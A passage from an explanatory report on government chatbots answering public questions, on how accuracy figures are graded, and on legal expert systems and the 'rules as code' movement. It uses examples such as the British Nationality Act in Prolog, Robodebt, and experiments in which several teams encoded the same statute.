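| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

Experts evaluated 994 answers in the autumn trial. The winter sample was 1,155 answers, 174 of which the system graded automatically because they resembled answers to similar questions. The office gives conflicting sample sizes for the summer trial, with 800 questions in one place and 13% of the total in another, which would be about 230.

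These are good results, but "accuracy" here means roughly the absence of an error. The evaluators had a higher category, "golden", for answers that were fully correct and useful. In the autumn trial, 80.5% of answers reached it, up from 66% in the summer. About one answer in seven therefore contained no outright error but still needed improvement. In the winter trial, the most common complaint was a link to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. Some of these answers might have failed under the British rule, which requires an answer to meet every standard of published content. Comparing 96.7% with 90% therefore doesn't show that the Canadian system is better.

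User feedback became less positive as accuracy rose. The office attributes the lower winter approval to more complex topics. An agency that watched only user ratings would have concluded that the system was getting worse.

The trials also show how much an operator can influence a chatbot's answers beyond choosing its sources. The team wrote special instructions for ten departments. When the government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, the team added instructions for budget questions within an hour, then tested questions and corrected links as soon as the new pages appeared. The chatbot accurately answered all the public's questions about the announcement. This result depended on people rewriting prompts and checking answers, as well as on access to the official pages.

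AI Answers also avoided a problem with the MyCity bot, which could not accurately describe its own terms. In the autumn trial, 462 questions were about the AI Answers service itself. The team wrote a page about the service and gave the system access to it.

Checking the answers also led every partner department to find problems on its own official pages. The employment department, for example, found outdated instructions for submitting forms. An answer that repeated them would have been faithful to the source but still misled the user. The evaluators caught the problem because they knew the subject and did not just compare the answer with the page.

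### Can agencies grade their own answers?

The high accuracy figures for GOV.UK Chat, AI Answers and the CRA's chatbot all come from the governments that run them. The figures may still be right, since department staff often know the rules better than anyone else, and only the operator can see a representative sample of what people ask. But the Canadian audit is a reason to be cautious about internal grading, because the auditors also checked how the CRA evaluated its human agents.

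The Canada Revenue Agency reported in its briefing notes for the parliamentary hearing that its agents were 94% accurate, based on more than 130,000 reviews in a year. In its opening remarks to the committee, the agency said the 94% applied only to calls about a taxpayer's own file, and described the auditors' 167 calls as a small sample. The auditors re-examined 51 of the agency's evaluations. The agency had rated every business tax call in that sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer had passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. With so few evaluations the percentages are rough, but they suggest that internal reviewers notice false statements more reliably than omissions. Such reviewers could easily miss the fault in an answer like the one about the £33,000 pension,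 in which every cited rule is right.

*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether the tools work. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) warns that incorrect answers could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. Singapore began public testing of a government-wide chatbot in August 2026. The agencies behind it told CNA that it would not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, so people there can still reach someone who can ask about their other income.

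## What did legal expert systems show?

GOV.UK Chat had the right rule about winter fuel payments but still gave a pensioner an unjustified "no". In legal expert systems, which researchers began building in the 1970s, a rule engine applied the rules, and it could not compare an income with a threshold until someone supplied the income. These systems had no language model, so their record shows how much coded rules can achieve on their own.

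Legal expert systems applied their rules reliably, but people still had to decide what many of the law's terms meant. Most of the research systems never gained regular users, although simpler rule-based programs became routine in tax and benefits.

### How the program reaches a conclusion

An expert system stores the law in a rule base as statements of the form "A if B and C". Its rule engine starts from the user's question, finds a rule whose conclusion would answer it, and tries to establish each of that rule's conditions, using further rules where it can. If neither a rule nor a stored fact settles a condition, the program prompts the user for the answer. It records the rules it uses and can print them as a chain of reasons.

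The best-known example covers the *British Nationality Act 1981*, which created several new classes of citizenship. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated much of it into a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect on 1 January 1983 is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Simplified a little, the clauses look like this, with X and Z standing for people and D and E for dates:

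```
1. citizen(X, D)       if acquired(X, E) and E is not after D
                       and alive(X, D) and not lost(X, E, D)
2. acquired(X, E)      if born_in_UK(X) and birth_date(X, E)
                       and E is not before 1 Jan 1983
                       and good_parent(X, E)
3. good_parent(X, E)   if parent(Z, X) and citizen(Z, E)
4. good_parent(X, E)   if parent(Z, X) and settled(Z, E)
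5. parent(Z, X)        if father(Z, X)
6. parent(Z, X)        if mother(Z, X)
```

A seventh rule, from section 11, covers people born before 1983. They became British citizens on 1 January 1983 if, immediately before that date, they were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with a right of abode in Britain, unless an exception applied.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984.

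| What the engine needs | Where it gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peter's place and date of birth | User | United Kingdom, 3 May 1983 |
| Birth on or after 1 January 1983 | Calculation | Yes |
| A parent of Peter | User, rule 5 | William, his father |
| William's citizenship on 3 May 1983 | User, section 11 rule, rule 1 | Citizen since 1 January 1983 |
| A parent who qualifies | Rule 3 | Yes |
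| Peter's acquisition of citizenship | Rule 2 | On 3 May 1983 |
| Peter alive, citizenship not lost | User | Yes |
| Peter's citizenship on 16 January 1984 | Rule 1 | Yes |

When the program asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" to see the rules that make the question relevant. Once the program gives a result, the user can type "how" to see the last rule and its conditions, then "how 2" to see the second condition explained in the same way. An official could check this chain of rules against the act line by line.

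The deduction is sound, but the user has done some of the hardest legal work. One question asks whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force", and the user types "yes". The question about Peter's father also depends on a legal definition. In 1983, a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children under section 50, though under section 47 a later marriage could make a child legitimate. The published dialogue leaves these rules out to keep the example short. If a system in actual use left them out, it would accept the name of an unmarried father, which most users would give, and would reach the wrong result through valid deduction.

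### Where someone has to decide

If William had been a foreign national, the engine would have turned to rule 4, which depends on whether he was settled in the United Kingdom. The act defines "settled" using "ordinarily resident", which it defines only in part. Elsewhere it requires "good character" or "sufficient knowledge of English" and defines neither. The engine replaces each term with its definition until it reaches terms that have none.

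Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest way to handle a vague condition, which is to assume it is met and attach it to the answer, so that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". A program can also ask the user whether the condition is met, or adopt one reading in advance as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb applies equally to every applicant, but the person who writes it decides a legal question for all of them.

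The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why better drafting cannot remove such terms. In a 1958 article, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart wrote that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of legal language open texture. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in unforeseen cases. For example, when a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to choose between a quiet park and the child's enjoyment.

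The ban is easy to code as a rule that X is banned if X is a vehicle. The engine will apply this rule without error to anything that someone has labelled a vehicle. If the programmer defines "vehicle" as anything with a motor, the toy car is banned without anyone having weighed the child's enjoyment.

Legislators also use open texture deliberately. In *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, Bench-Capon (1994) draws on experience in Britain's social security department, where drafters fixed some conditions tightly, such as age and residence, and left others loose so that officials could reach a just decision. One benefit went to married women who were too ill for paid work and for "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. Officials applied "substantial" so inconsistently that a tribunal eventually issued a definitive interpretation. It was more generous than the department had intended,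 and the government had the legislation amended. A program with one reading of "substantial" would have prevented the inconsistency, but its rules would have had to change twice, after the tribunal's decision and after the amendment.

### When "not found" becomes "not true"

Rule 1 requires that Peter has not lost his citizenship. Prolog checks such a condition by negation as failure. It tries every way of proving that Peter lost his citizenship and treats "not lost" as true if they all fail. This is reasonable only if the system has all the relevant rules and facts, an assumption logicians call the closed world assumption.

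Negation as failure suits the way legislators write, with a general rule followed by exceptions. Section 11 of the act adds another layer, because one of its exceptions applies "unless" some other condition holds. Layers like this can cause opposite errors. Suppose section 6 of the invented Heating Grant Act excludes households that have already received a fuel voucher this winter, unless they received it in an emergency. In the encoding, a household qualifies if its income is low enough and it is not excluded, and it is excluded if it had a voucher and there was no emergency.

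| True situation | What the file contains | Engine's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voucher | No mention of a voucher | Qualifies | Excluded |
| Emergency voucher | The voucher, but not the emergency | Excluded | Qualifies |

In both cases the rules are right, but a fact is missing and the engine still returns a definite answer. The nationality program reduces this risk by prompting the user for missing facts, which a system that processes files overnight cannot do. Even with prompting, an answer of "no" that means "not that I know of" has the same effect as a fact missing from the file.

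The researchers found a worse case in section 1(2), under which a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The natural encoding is that the baby is a citizen if it is not the case that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent. If nobody knows who the parents are, the engine searches for a qualifying parent and finds none. It then concludes that the baby was not born to one, and refuses citizenship. Parliament intended the opposite, because "shown" requires evidence about the parents and there is none.

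The team repaired the rule so that it blocks citizenship only after someone has identified both parents and shown that neither qualified. Proving that a person was neither a citizen nor settled would have required too many more rules, so the program leaves that question to the user as well. The analysis also revealed a gap in the act. If somebody later identifies the parents and neither qualified, the original conclusion no longer holds, but the act has no provision for withdrawing the child's citizenship.

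Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* describes a general difficulty with negation as failure. When a programmer writes only "A if B", negation as failure adds "and only if B", whether or not the legislature meant that. Kowalski proposes using negation as failure only where someone has explicitly declared that the list of ways to establish A is complete. The Nationality Act contains such a declaration in section 37, under which nobody can hold one of the listed forms of citizenship except under the act. Many statutes have none, so a benefit rule in another act could make the "only if" false.

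### Leith's attack and the replies

Philip Leith, who had trained in computer science before moving to a law school, attacked the whole approach in his 1986 article *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The Guardian covered the dispute the following spring and printed an article by Kowalski. Leith restated his argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

Leith mainly argues that law is "agonistic", meaning that its content comes from conflict between parties who stand to gain from different readings. Leith and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules and thought that the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge. One who worked on alcohol licensing said the courts had defined every word of the statute, because the businesses involved would pay to argue any point. Leith imagines two litigants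 waving printouts at a judge, each showing that its owner should win.

This objection is serious for a program that predicts the outcome of litigation, but weaker for one that tells Peter he is British. People hire barristers for disputed cases, not to establish that a child born in Leeds to two British parents is a citizen. Most agency decisions are similarly uncontested, although the agency cannot always tell in advance which ones will be disputed.

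Another of Leith's objections, that the programmers misunderstood logic, is weaker. Leith accuses them of treating legal rules as counterfactuals, but equates a counterfactual with a plain "if … then" statement, when it actually concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. Sergot and colleagues discuss real counterfactuals in the act, such as the position of someone who would have become a citizen "but for his having died", and report that coding them was extremely tedious. Leith also reprints, as an example of the method, the team's first attempt at section 1(1), which they call inadequate and replace in the same article.

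The team had answered part of the criticism in advance. They wrote that they wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning, and that they had picked this act partly because no court had yet interpreted it. Leith can fairly reply that members of the group made much larger claims elsewhere. In 1980, for example, Kowalski called first-order logic the only language suitable for representing information.

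Bench-Capon offers the best defence, though he was replying to another critic, the lawyer Robert Moles, who objected that law does not consist of rules. Bench-Capon answers that a coded rule merely permits the program to draw an inference. A condition such as "resident in the UK" is shorthand for "the responsible judge holds that the claimant is resident", so whoever answers the question is making a legal decision or predicting one. If the rule base also contains generalisations from past cases, such as that judges have always found widows deserving, it must label them so that the user can reject them. Bench-Capon concedes that Moles's criticism may fairly apply to the original nationality program, which lacked these refinements.

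The defence works only for users who know that they are exercising legal judgment each time they type "yes". Benefit officers and advisers can learn this, but members of the public, such as the swimmer's parents using the American tax assistant, usually haven't been taught it.

### Adding an expert's knowledge, or the cases

Other builders tried to supply the judgment that a statute leaves open. The lawyers Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind published the Latent Damage System in 1988. It dealt with the time limits for suing over negligence when the damage stays hidden, as with a badly designed foundation. Under the Latent Damage Act 1986, a claimant has six years from the damage or three years from the time when they could reasonably have known of it, whichever ends later, but never more than fifteen years from the negligent act. In years, the deadline is

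min(max(damage + 6, knowledge + 3), negligence + 15)

If an engineer made the mistake in 1987, the foundation cracked in 1989 and the owner could first have known about it in 1997, the three terms end in 1995, 2000 and 2002, and the owner has until 2000 to sue. If the cracks had stayed hidden until 2001, the fifteen-year limit would have cut off the claim in 2002.

A pocket calculator can do this sum, but lawyers need help with its inputs, such as when the damage occurred and what a reasonable owner would have noticed. The project tried to put Capper's expertise in this area of law into the rules. According to Leith, the system was one of the few available to the public, and it covered six pages of dense legislation. Susskind credited legal theory with helping in eleven parts of the work, from choosing the software to recognising the system's limits. Bench-Capon accepts that legal theory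 may have helped these two authors but doubts that other builders need it.

James Popple's SHYSTER, completed at the Australian National University in 1993, reasoned from decided cases. For each area of law, a legal expert listed the features that mattered and recorded which were present in each precedent and who won. SHYSTER measured how close a new case was to each precedent, recommended the outcome of the nearest one, and wrote an argument that followed that precedent and distinguished those with the opposite outcome. Popple applied it to parts of Australian copyright, contract, property and administrative law.

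An invented example shows the principle. Suppose the question is whether a courier is an employee, and the expert has listed four features.

| | Owns the van | Fixed hours | Uniform | May send a substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent A | No | Yes | Yes | No | Employee |
| Precedent B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Contractor |
| New courier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? |

The new courier differs from precedent A in one feature and from precedent B in three, so if all the features count equally, the program would recommend "employee". This comparison is more disciplined than the vector searches described earlier, because a lawyer chose every feature and the user can see which ones matched. But a feature missing from the list cannot affect the result. If a court rules next year that the deciding factor is who bears the risk of having no orders, the expert must add a column and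 reread every precedent to fill it in.

### Accuracy, coverage, upkeep and use

Hardly anyone measured how accurate these systems were. Sergot and colleagues tested their program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people, and never meant to turn it into a working service. Leith complains that developers tested very few expert systems in any meaningful way. Nobody seems to have tested an expert system of the period in anything like the way Magesh and colleagues tested the commercial research tools. The case for accuracy therefore rests on the design, which guarantees that a system applies its rules correctly but not that the rules or facts are correct.

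Fariba Sadri, then a student, coded about 50 of the act's 73 pages as some 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The omitted parts were mostly amendments to other acts, offences, and decisions at the minister's discretion. The microcomputer on which the team demonstrated the program could hold only about 150 of the rules, a limit that no longer applies.

Sergot and colleagues concluded that law largely avoids the worst problem in building expert systems, getting knowledge out of experts' heads, because legislators have already written it down. Forty years later, Chalkidis and colleagues blame the same "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the failure of rule-based systems to scale, and mention the immense manual effort of translating statutes. Both can be right, because Sergot and colleagues' two months of work produced only a first version of one new and unusually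 self-contained act. Linking it to immigration law, adding court decisions as they arrived and having lawyers check the result would have taken much more work.

The program was hard to maintain even during those two months. Because a later marriage could make a child legitimate, the coders had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on a given date", and then change every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, the team wrote, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a small change stayed small. Parliament has since amended the act, extending section 1(1) to births in certain overseas territories and, from 2006, relaxing the rule on unmarried fathers. A consolidated copy of the *British Nationality Act 1981* from 2020 opens with a warning that editors have yet to add some amendments, so a team maintaining the program could not have relied on that copy alone.

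Keeping the code close to the wording of the act makes such changes easier to trace, and this was one of the original aims. Bench-Capon and Coenen make the related point that British social security officials rarely open the legislation itself and work instead from materials that ultimately rest on it. *LE for LA* continues the effort to make the code readable by restating section 1(1) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute, so that a lawyer could check the rules without learning Prolog.

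Adoption was poor. Leith reports that a sentencing program for magistrates never got beyond demonstrations, and that hospital staff did not use Mycin, the medical system that had inspired much of the field, once it reached the wards. The developers had not asked what their users needed. Leith thinks magistrates had little trouble with the technical rules and saw no reason to let a program structure the part of the job they considered their own. Susskind (2010), in *Legal Informatics*, puts more of the responsibility on lawyers for being too slow to adapt to what the technology offers. Hourly billing gives lawyers a reason to resist faster methods, but it would not explain why salaried magistrates' clerks and doctors did not use the systems either.

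### Why rules lasted in tax and benefits

Leith's conclusion that expert systems failed depends partly on what counts as one. Leith mentions the online questionnaires of NHS Direct, the British health advice service, which led users through fixed questions about symptoms, but dismisses them as simple decision trees, at most distantly related to expert systems. That is fair if the standard is the promised robot lawyer, but simple programs like these are the ones that agencies kept, including the American Interactive Tax Assistant. Commercial tax programs such as TurboTax have turned taxpayers' answers into completed returns since the 1980s. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, Danish public authorities run case-management systems on coded rules about deadlines and required steps, using an engine built into commercial software.

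The law in these fields is unusually well suited to expert systems because much of it consists of amounts, dates and ages, which legislators chose so that thousands of officials would apply them alike. Tax law also has open-textured terms, which take judgment to apply, such as whether a trip was for business. A tax program can leave those judgments to the taxpayer, who signs the return and bears the consequences. Benefit offices have trained staff who can make them, and often have the relevant facts on file.

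The number of cases matters at least as much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that coding a set of rules costs €200,000, that the rules last five years, and that keeping them current costs €60,000 a year. The yearly cost is then

200,000 / 5 + 60,000 = €100,000

If the system saves €5 of staff time per case, it pays for itself at 20,000 cases a year. A national income tax generates that many cases within hours of the filing season opening, while disputes over hidden building damage may never generate that many in a year. Tax law also changes on a predictable schedule, and a company with millions of customers can afford to employ people to recode it every year.

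The same volume multiplies any mistake, and some governments have applied a wrong rule to very large numbers of people before correcting it.

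## Does law written as code match the enacted law?

The software behind Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, consistently applied a rule that was not in the statute. The scheme raised hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and it ended in a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

Supporters of rules as code, a movement that took off around 2018, want governments to write the coded version of a law themselves, preferably while drafting the law, and to publish the code for everyone to use. That should make mistakes easier to find, but it cannot rule them out, because anyone who encodes a legal text has to interpret it. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), fifteen teams were asked to turn the same short bankruptcy provision into software, and thirteen of the programs gave wrong or incomplete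 advice.

### Two ways to automate the wrong rule

The Colorado Benefits Management System assessed claims for food assistance and other benefits. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, reported in 2008 that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Escher and colleagues write that the system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that did not appear in any legal text or administrative material.

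Robodebt went wrong in a different way. The benefits in question depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half with no income at all. Her yearly total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200 (invented figures), the system finds an overpayment of

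13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

She owes nothing. The average is accurate for someone with a steady income, so the method did the most harm to people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Colorado's programmers departed from the rules that officials meant to apply, whereas Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, but the policy had no basis in the statute. The assessments that Escher and colleagues cite suggest that the averaging was deliberate, although some accounts describe it as a legal error that slipped into the code. The designers wanted to be "tough on welfare" and to save money, and they preferred an efficient design to standards proposed by lawyers and officials. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a documented case of automated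 decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control.

These failures call for different checks. Testers could have found Colorado's errors by comparing the software with the state's benefit rules. Robodebt's software matched its specification, so testers would have had to compare the specification with the statute to find the error, and someone in government would have had to act on what they found.

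### What rules as code changes

*Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an introduction written for the OECD, describes rules as code as creating an official version of government rules that computers can act on. Putting a statute online as a PDF, or even as structured text, does not count, because a computer can display the text but cannot apply it.

Researchers wrote the British Nationality Act program by translating a statute that parliament had already passed. Under rules as code, the government itself writes and endorses the code. Drafters and programmers work on the text and the code together, so a problem in the code can still lead to a change in the text. The government then publishes the code, and companies and agencies can connect their own systems to it.

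The best argument for an official encoding of the law is that payroll companies, banks and benefit agencies already turn the law into software, mostly out of public view, and each can make its own mistakes. Mohun and Roberts report that Britain's financial regulator thought translating its rules once for everyone might be much more efficient than leaving hundreds of institutions to do it separately. But an error in a shared official version reaches every system that uses it, whereas separate encodings at least give people a chance to notice that two systems disagree.

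Many projects have encoded laws that already existed. *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code* reports that advocates disagree about this practice, and that some believe the full benefits come only from encoding a law while drafting it.

### Three weeks in New Zealand

The project that gave the movement its name began in late January 2018, when New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab brought together a core team of nine for three weeks. The team included two legislative drafters, a policy analyst, specialists from the tax department and one software developer. Digital.govt.nz's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* describes their work on two existing statutes. The Rates Rebate Act gives low-income homeowners a refund of part of their local property tax, up to NZ$620 a year at the time. The Holidays Act guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave.

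The team first drew a model of the concepts in each act and a second model of the questions someone must answer to reach a decision. It then used these models to write legislative text, pseudocode (structured English for programmers) and working code side by side. The report concludes that this ensured the versions matched, "eliminating translation errors".

In the published extracts, the code does not match the draft text. Under the draft, a retirement village resident qualifies only if their unit "is not separately rated", meaning it has no property tax bill of its own. The code checks whether the resident has a unit, but not whether the unit is separately rated. It also sets "has a unit" to false on the line before that check, so no resident could qualify under the code as printed.

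The subsidy formula has a similar problem. The draft text gives it on one line, without brackets:

income − base-rate / number of dependants × 10% × payment made

The code calculates

(income − base-rate) / (number of dependants × 10% × payment made)

The base rate is $15,000. For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a property tax bill of $2,000, the code returns $25. The formula in the text gives minus $1,475,000 under the usual order of operations. The code also gives richer households larger rebates, although a rebate for low incomes should give them smaller ones.

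Nobody received money under this formula, which the team had deliberately simplified for what it called a proof of concept. A few test cases would have exposed both faults, and the team reports that it had no time to test draft code with users early on. Still, the text and the code did not match, even though the team wrote them together in the same room.

The exercise was more successful at finding weaknesses in the law. The Holidays Act counts leave in weeks and assumes a standard working week, so employers and payroll companies struggle to work out how much leave someone with irregular hours has used. The Rates Rebate Act mixes the eligibility test with the calculation, so every ratepayer is eligible but most are entitled to nothing. The team's main conclusion was that a law is difficult to encode if its drafters did not have encoding in mind.

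### What came of the projects

According to Mohun and Roberts, New Zealand used the approach for two public tools, one that helps parents find out what financial support they can get and one that calculates the rates rebate. Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration* (2019) records that the country's accident compensation agency tried the approach over six weeks of half-days in 2019 and concluded that it was valuable. That conclusion was the participants' own view of a way of working, so it is not evidence that the resulting rules were right. Digital.govt.nz's *What is Better Rules* (2020) lists further trials, including one on Wellington's new district plan and one on government payroll.

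In 2018, the Australian state of New South Wales started a programme using OpenFisca, an open-source platform from France for coded tax and benefit rules. The team gave each piece of legislation its own module. It also built a form generator that gets its questions from the coded rules, sends the user's answers back and displays the result, so that several agencies can use the same rules. According to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for public sector innovation, the state also reported making a digital version of its Community Gaming Regulation, which covers charity raffles and similar games. This shows that a government can publish a regulation as both text and code. To learn whether the two agree, someone would have to run real cases through the code and compare the results with the regulator's decisions.

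French researchers have worked on programming languages for law. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that aims to follow the law "section by section, clause by clause" and makes it easier to prove that a program is correct. Such a proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification may itself misstate the law, so Robodebt's software might well have passed. A related language, Catala, partly addresses this problem by placing each piece of code next to the article it implements, so a lawyer can check them together. It also lets programmers write a general rule followed by exceptions. When its designers encoded France's family benefits in 2021, they found an error in the official calculator, which shows that careful encoding can also help check software a government already runs.

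In 2020, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted rules as code on a large scale. Work has continued since, notably in Jersey, where the Legislative Drafting Office reported to the island's parliament in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026). But none of the projects described here seems to have published a systematic comparison of its code with decisions by courts or officials, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from experiments.

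### When several people encode the same text

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia, who had already worked together on encoding projects, encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act. They each had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. They used a language designed for legal rules, in which a coder can mark something as an obligation or a permission and give an exception priority over a general rule. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. Before the second week they met for two hours to agree on the basic terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

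The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms two coders shared by the average number they defined. If one coder defines 20 terms and another 30, and 5 terms match, the similarity is 5 / 25, or 20%. They applied the same measure to whole rules, then repeated it after removing differences in spelling, tense and format.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
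|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

These figures overstate the legal disagreement because the measure counts rules as different even when they produce the same results. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two. One participant encoded an exclusion for computer programs in one rule, while another used three.

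Some of the differences did concern the law. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. The act also lists matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Lawyers read "shall" as imposing a duty, but one of the three coders left the duty out. If all three had left it out, they would have agreed perfectly and the measure would not have shown the error. The experiment also had only three coders and used different sections each week, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the meeting. A more informative test would run the finished encodings on the same cases and count how often the outcomes differ.

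Escher and colleagues came closer to that by running test cases through every program their participants wrote. They recruited 19 computer scientists and six law students. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine had one or two computer scientists. Each team had up to five hours to build a tool that advises people on part of the US Bankruptcy Code.

Bankruptcy in the United States cancels many debts, but the provision lists exceptions. Child support, alimony and debts from fraud remain, as do educational debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nobody disputes that a court judges each debt separately, yet only two of the fifteen tools did this correctly, one from each kind of team. Several tools stopped at the first "yes". They would tell a man who owed both child support and student loans that he still had to pay the child support, then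 end without a question about the loans, which a court might cancel. Other teams concluded that fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. A participant in one pair said that this did not seem right but was what the text seemed to mean.

The law students generally understood the provision, but the code often did not reflect that understanding. Most wrote an outline of questions for their partner, often without specifying whether the program should stop or continue after an answer. Some programmers followed the written outline even after their partner had corrected it aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the program. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files worked together and eventually wrote the instructions in pseudocode.

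Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate, but only one of the six mixed teams and one of the nine computer science teams succeeded, which is too little evidence for or against that conclusion. The law students did make a clear difference to how teams handled the phrase "undue hardship". None of the computer science teams recognised it as ambiguous, and most repeated it to the user as a question. All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity. One referred the user to a lawyer, and the other five used the tests that courts have developed but turned them into stricter requirements than judges apply, so their tools would have discouraged some debtors who had a good case.

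The participants were students working for an afternoon, more like a hackathon team or a small charity than a tax software company with decades of experience. The most worrying result for a government is that the students missed the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular were confident the tools would be useful.

Better communication would not remove every difference, because some texts are ambiguous in their logic. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts the work of Layman Allen, who began studying such ambiguities in the 1950s. Suppose the Heating Grant Act stated that a household does not receive a grant unless it applies by 1 March. A programmer could code this to mean only that late applications fail, or that late applications fail and on-time ones succeed. Under the second reading, a wealthy household that applied in February would get the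 grant. Each conditional that can be read in two ways doubles the number of possible readings, and Allen found eight for one section of an American sales act. Courts nearly always adopted the same one because other sections of the act supplied the context, which a programmer working from a single section does not have.

For this reason, researchers have moved away from translating statutes word for word. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards methods of interpretation that bring law and code into closer agreement. The Australian copyright team recommends that coders read a section in the context of the whole act and consider its purpose and the case law before writing the rule and testing it on decided cases. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) presents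 a coding method based on the idea that the path from text to rule explains the rule.

### Which version is the law?

When the code and the enacted text disagree, someone has to decide which prevails. Suppose the official encoding of the Heating Grant Act requires a child under six, while section 5 requires a child under five. A family with an income of €1,600 and a five-year-old applies, and the software approves the grant.

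| Legal status of the code | Position of the family |
|---|---|
| The code is the law | The family is entitled to the grant, and the typing error is now the rule |
| The code is the government's official reading | The agency pays, but a court can reject the reading |
| The code is only an aid | The family was never entitled and may have to repay |

According to the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office, most people in the movement regard the human-language version as authoritative. A minority want the code to be the official source, from which a computer could generate the English text. This would at least prevent the two versions from diverging.

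Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argued against the minority's proposal in a 2021 report on New Zealand. According to Scoop's summary, *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*, they argued that having parliament enact code would undermine the separation of powers and the role of the courts, and would give the executive too much power. Officials and their contractors would write the code, few members of parliament could read what they were voting on, and judges would have no words to interpret in light of an act's purpose.

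The three do not oppose coded law as such. The New Zealand Law Foundation, which funded the report, notes in *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) that they wanted two laws then under review drafted in computer code. One was the Resource Management Act, which governs land use and the environment, and the other concerned internet filtering. These positions are compatible if the code helps people draft and apply a law while parliament continues to enact the law in words.

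Mohun and Roberts quote a critic of the whole approach, McIntyre, who warns that machines applying legislation would replace "the evolving values of the judiciary" with those of the programmer. They reply that agencies and companies already run the law as software, and that an official version would open this work to public scrutiny. Their reply is convincing about secrecy, since anyone could have looked up the word "beggar" in published code. It is weaker on McIntyre's point about change, since software keeps applying a word's old meaning until someone recodes it.

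Under Australia's constitution, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they decide only actual disputes, so a government cannot ask a judge to approve an encoding in advance. Its code is therefore only its own interpretation of the law, which can be challenged. Treating code this way seems right in other countries too, because it commits the agency to a public interpretation while leaving the final decision to the courts.

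Mohun and Roberts ask whether a government is liable when a company follows its official code and the code is wrong, but they do not settle the question. Under *OPM v. Richmond*, an American citizen who relied on incorrect official code could not expect a court to order a payment that the statute denies. A legislature that wants people to use official code could provide that nobody will face a penalty or a repayment demand for following it.

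### Which laws suit encoding

The New Zealand team thought encoding was worthwhile for laws that involve a calculation, determine eligibility from facts, or prescribe a process that people repeat often. One of its examples is the regulations that set out 14 steps for certifying that raw milk is fit to drink. A law that sets up a public body takes effect once, so a coded version has no benefit. The British Nationality Act had two further advantages for encoding. It was self-contained, and no court had yet interpreted it. The copyright experiment showed that encoding is harder when an act uses "including" to introduce an open list, because a program that checks only the listed items treats the examples as requirements.

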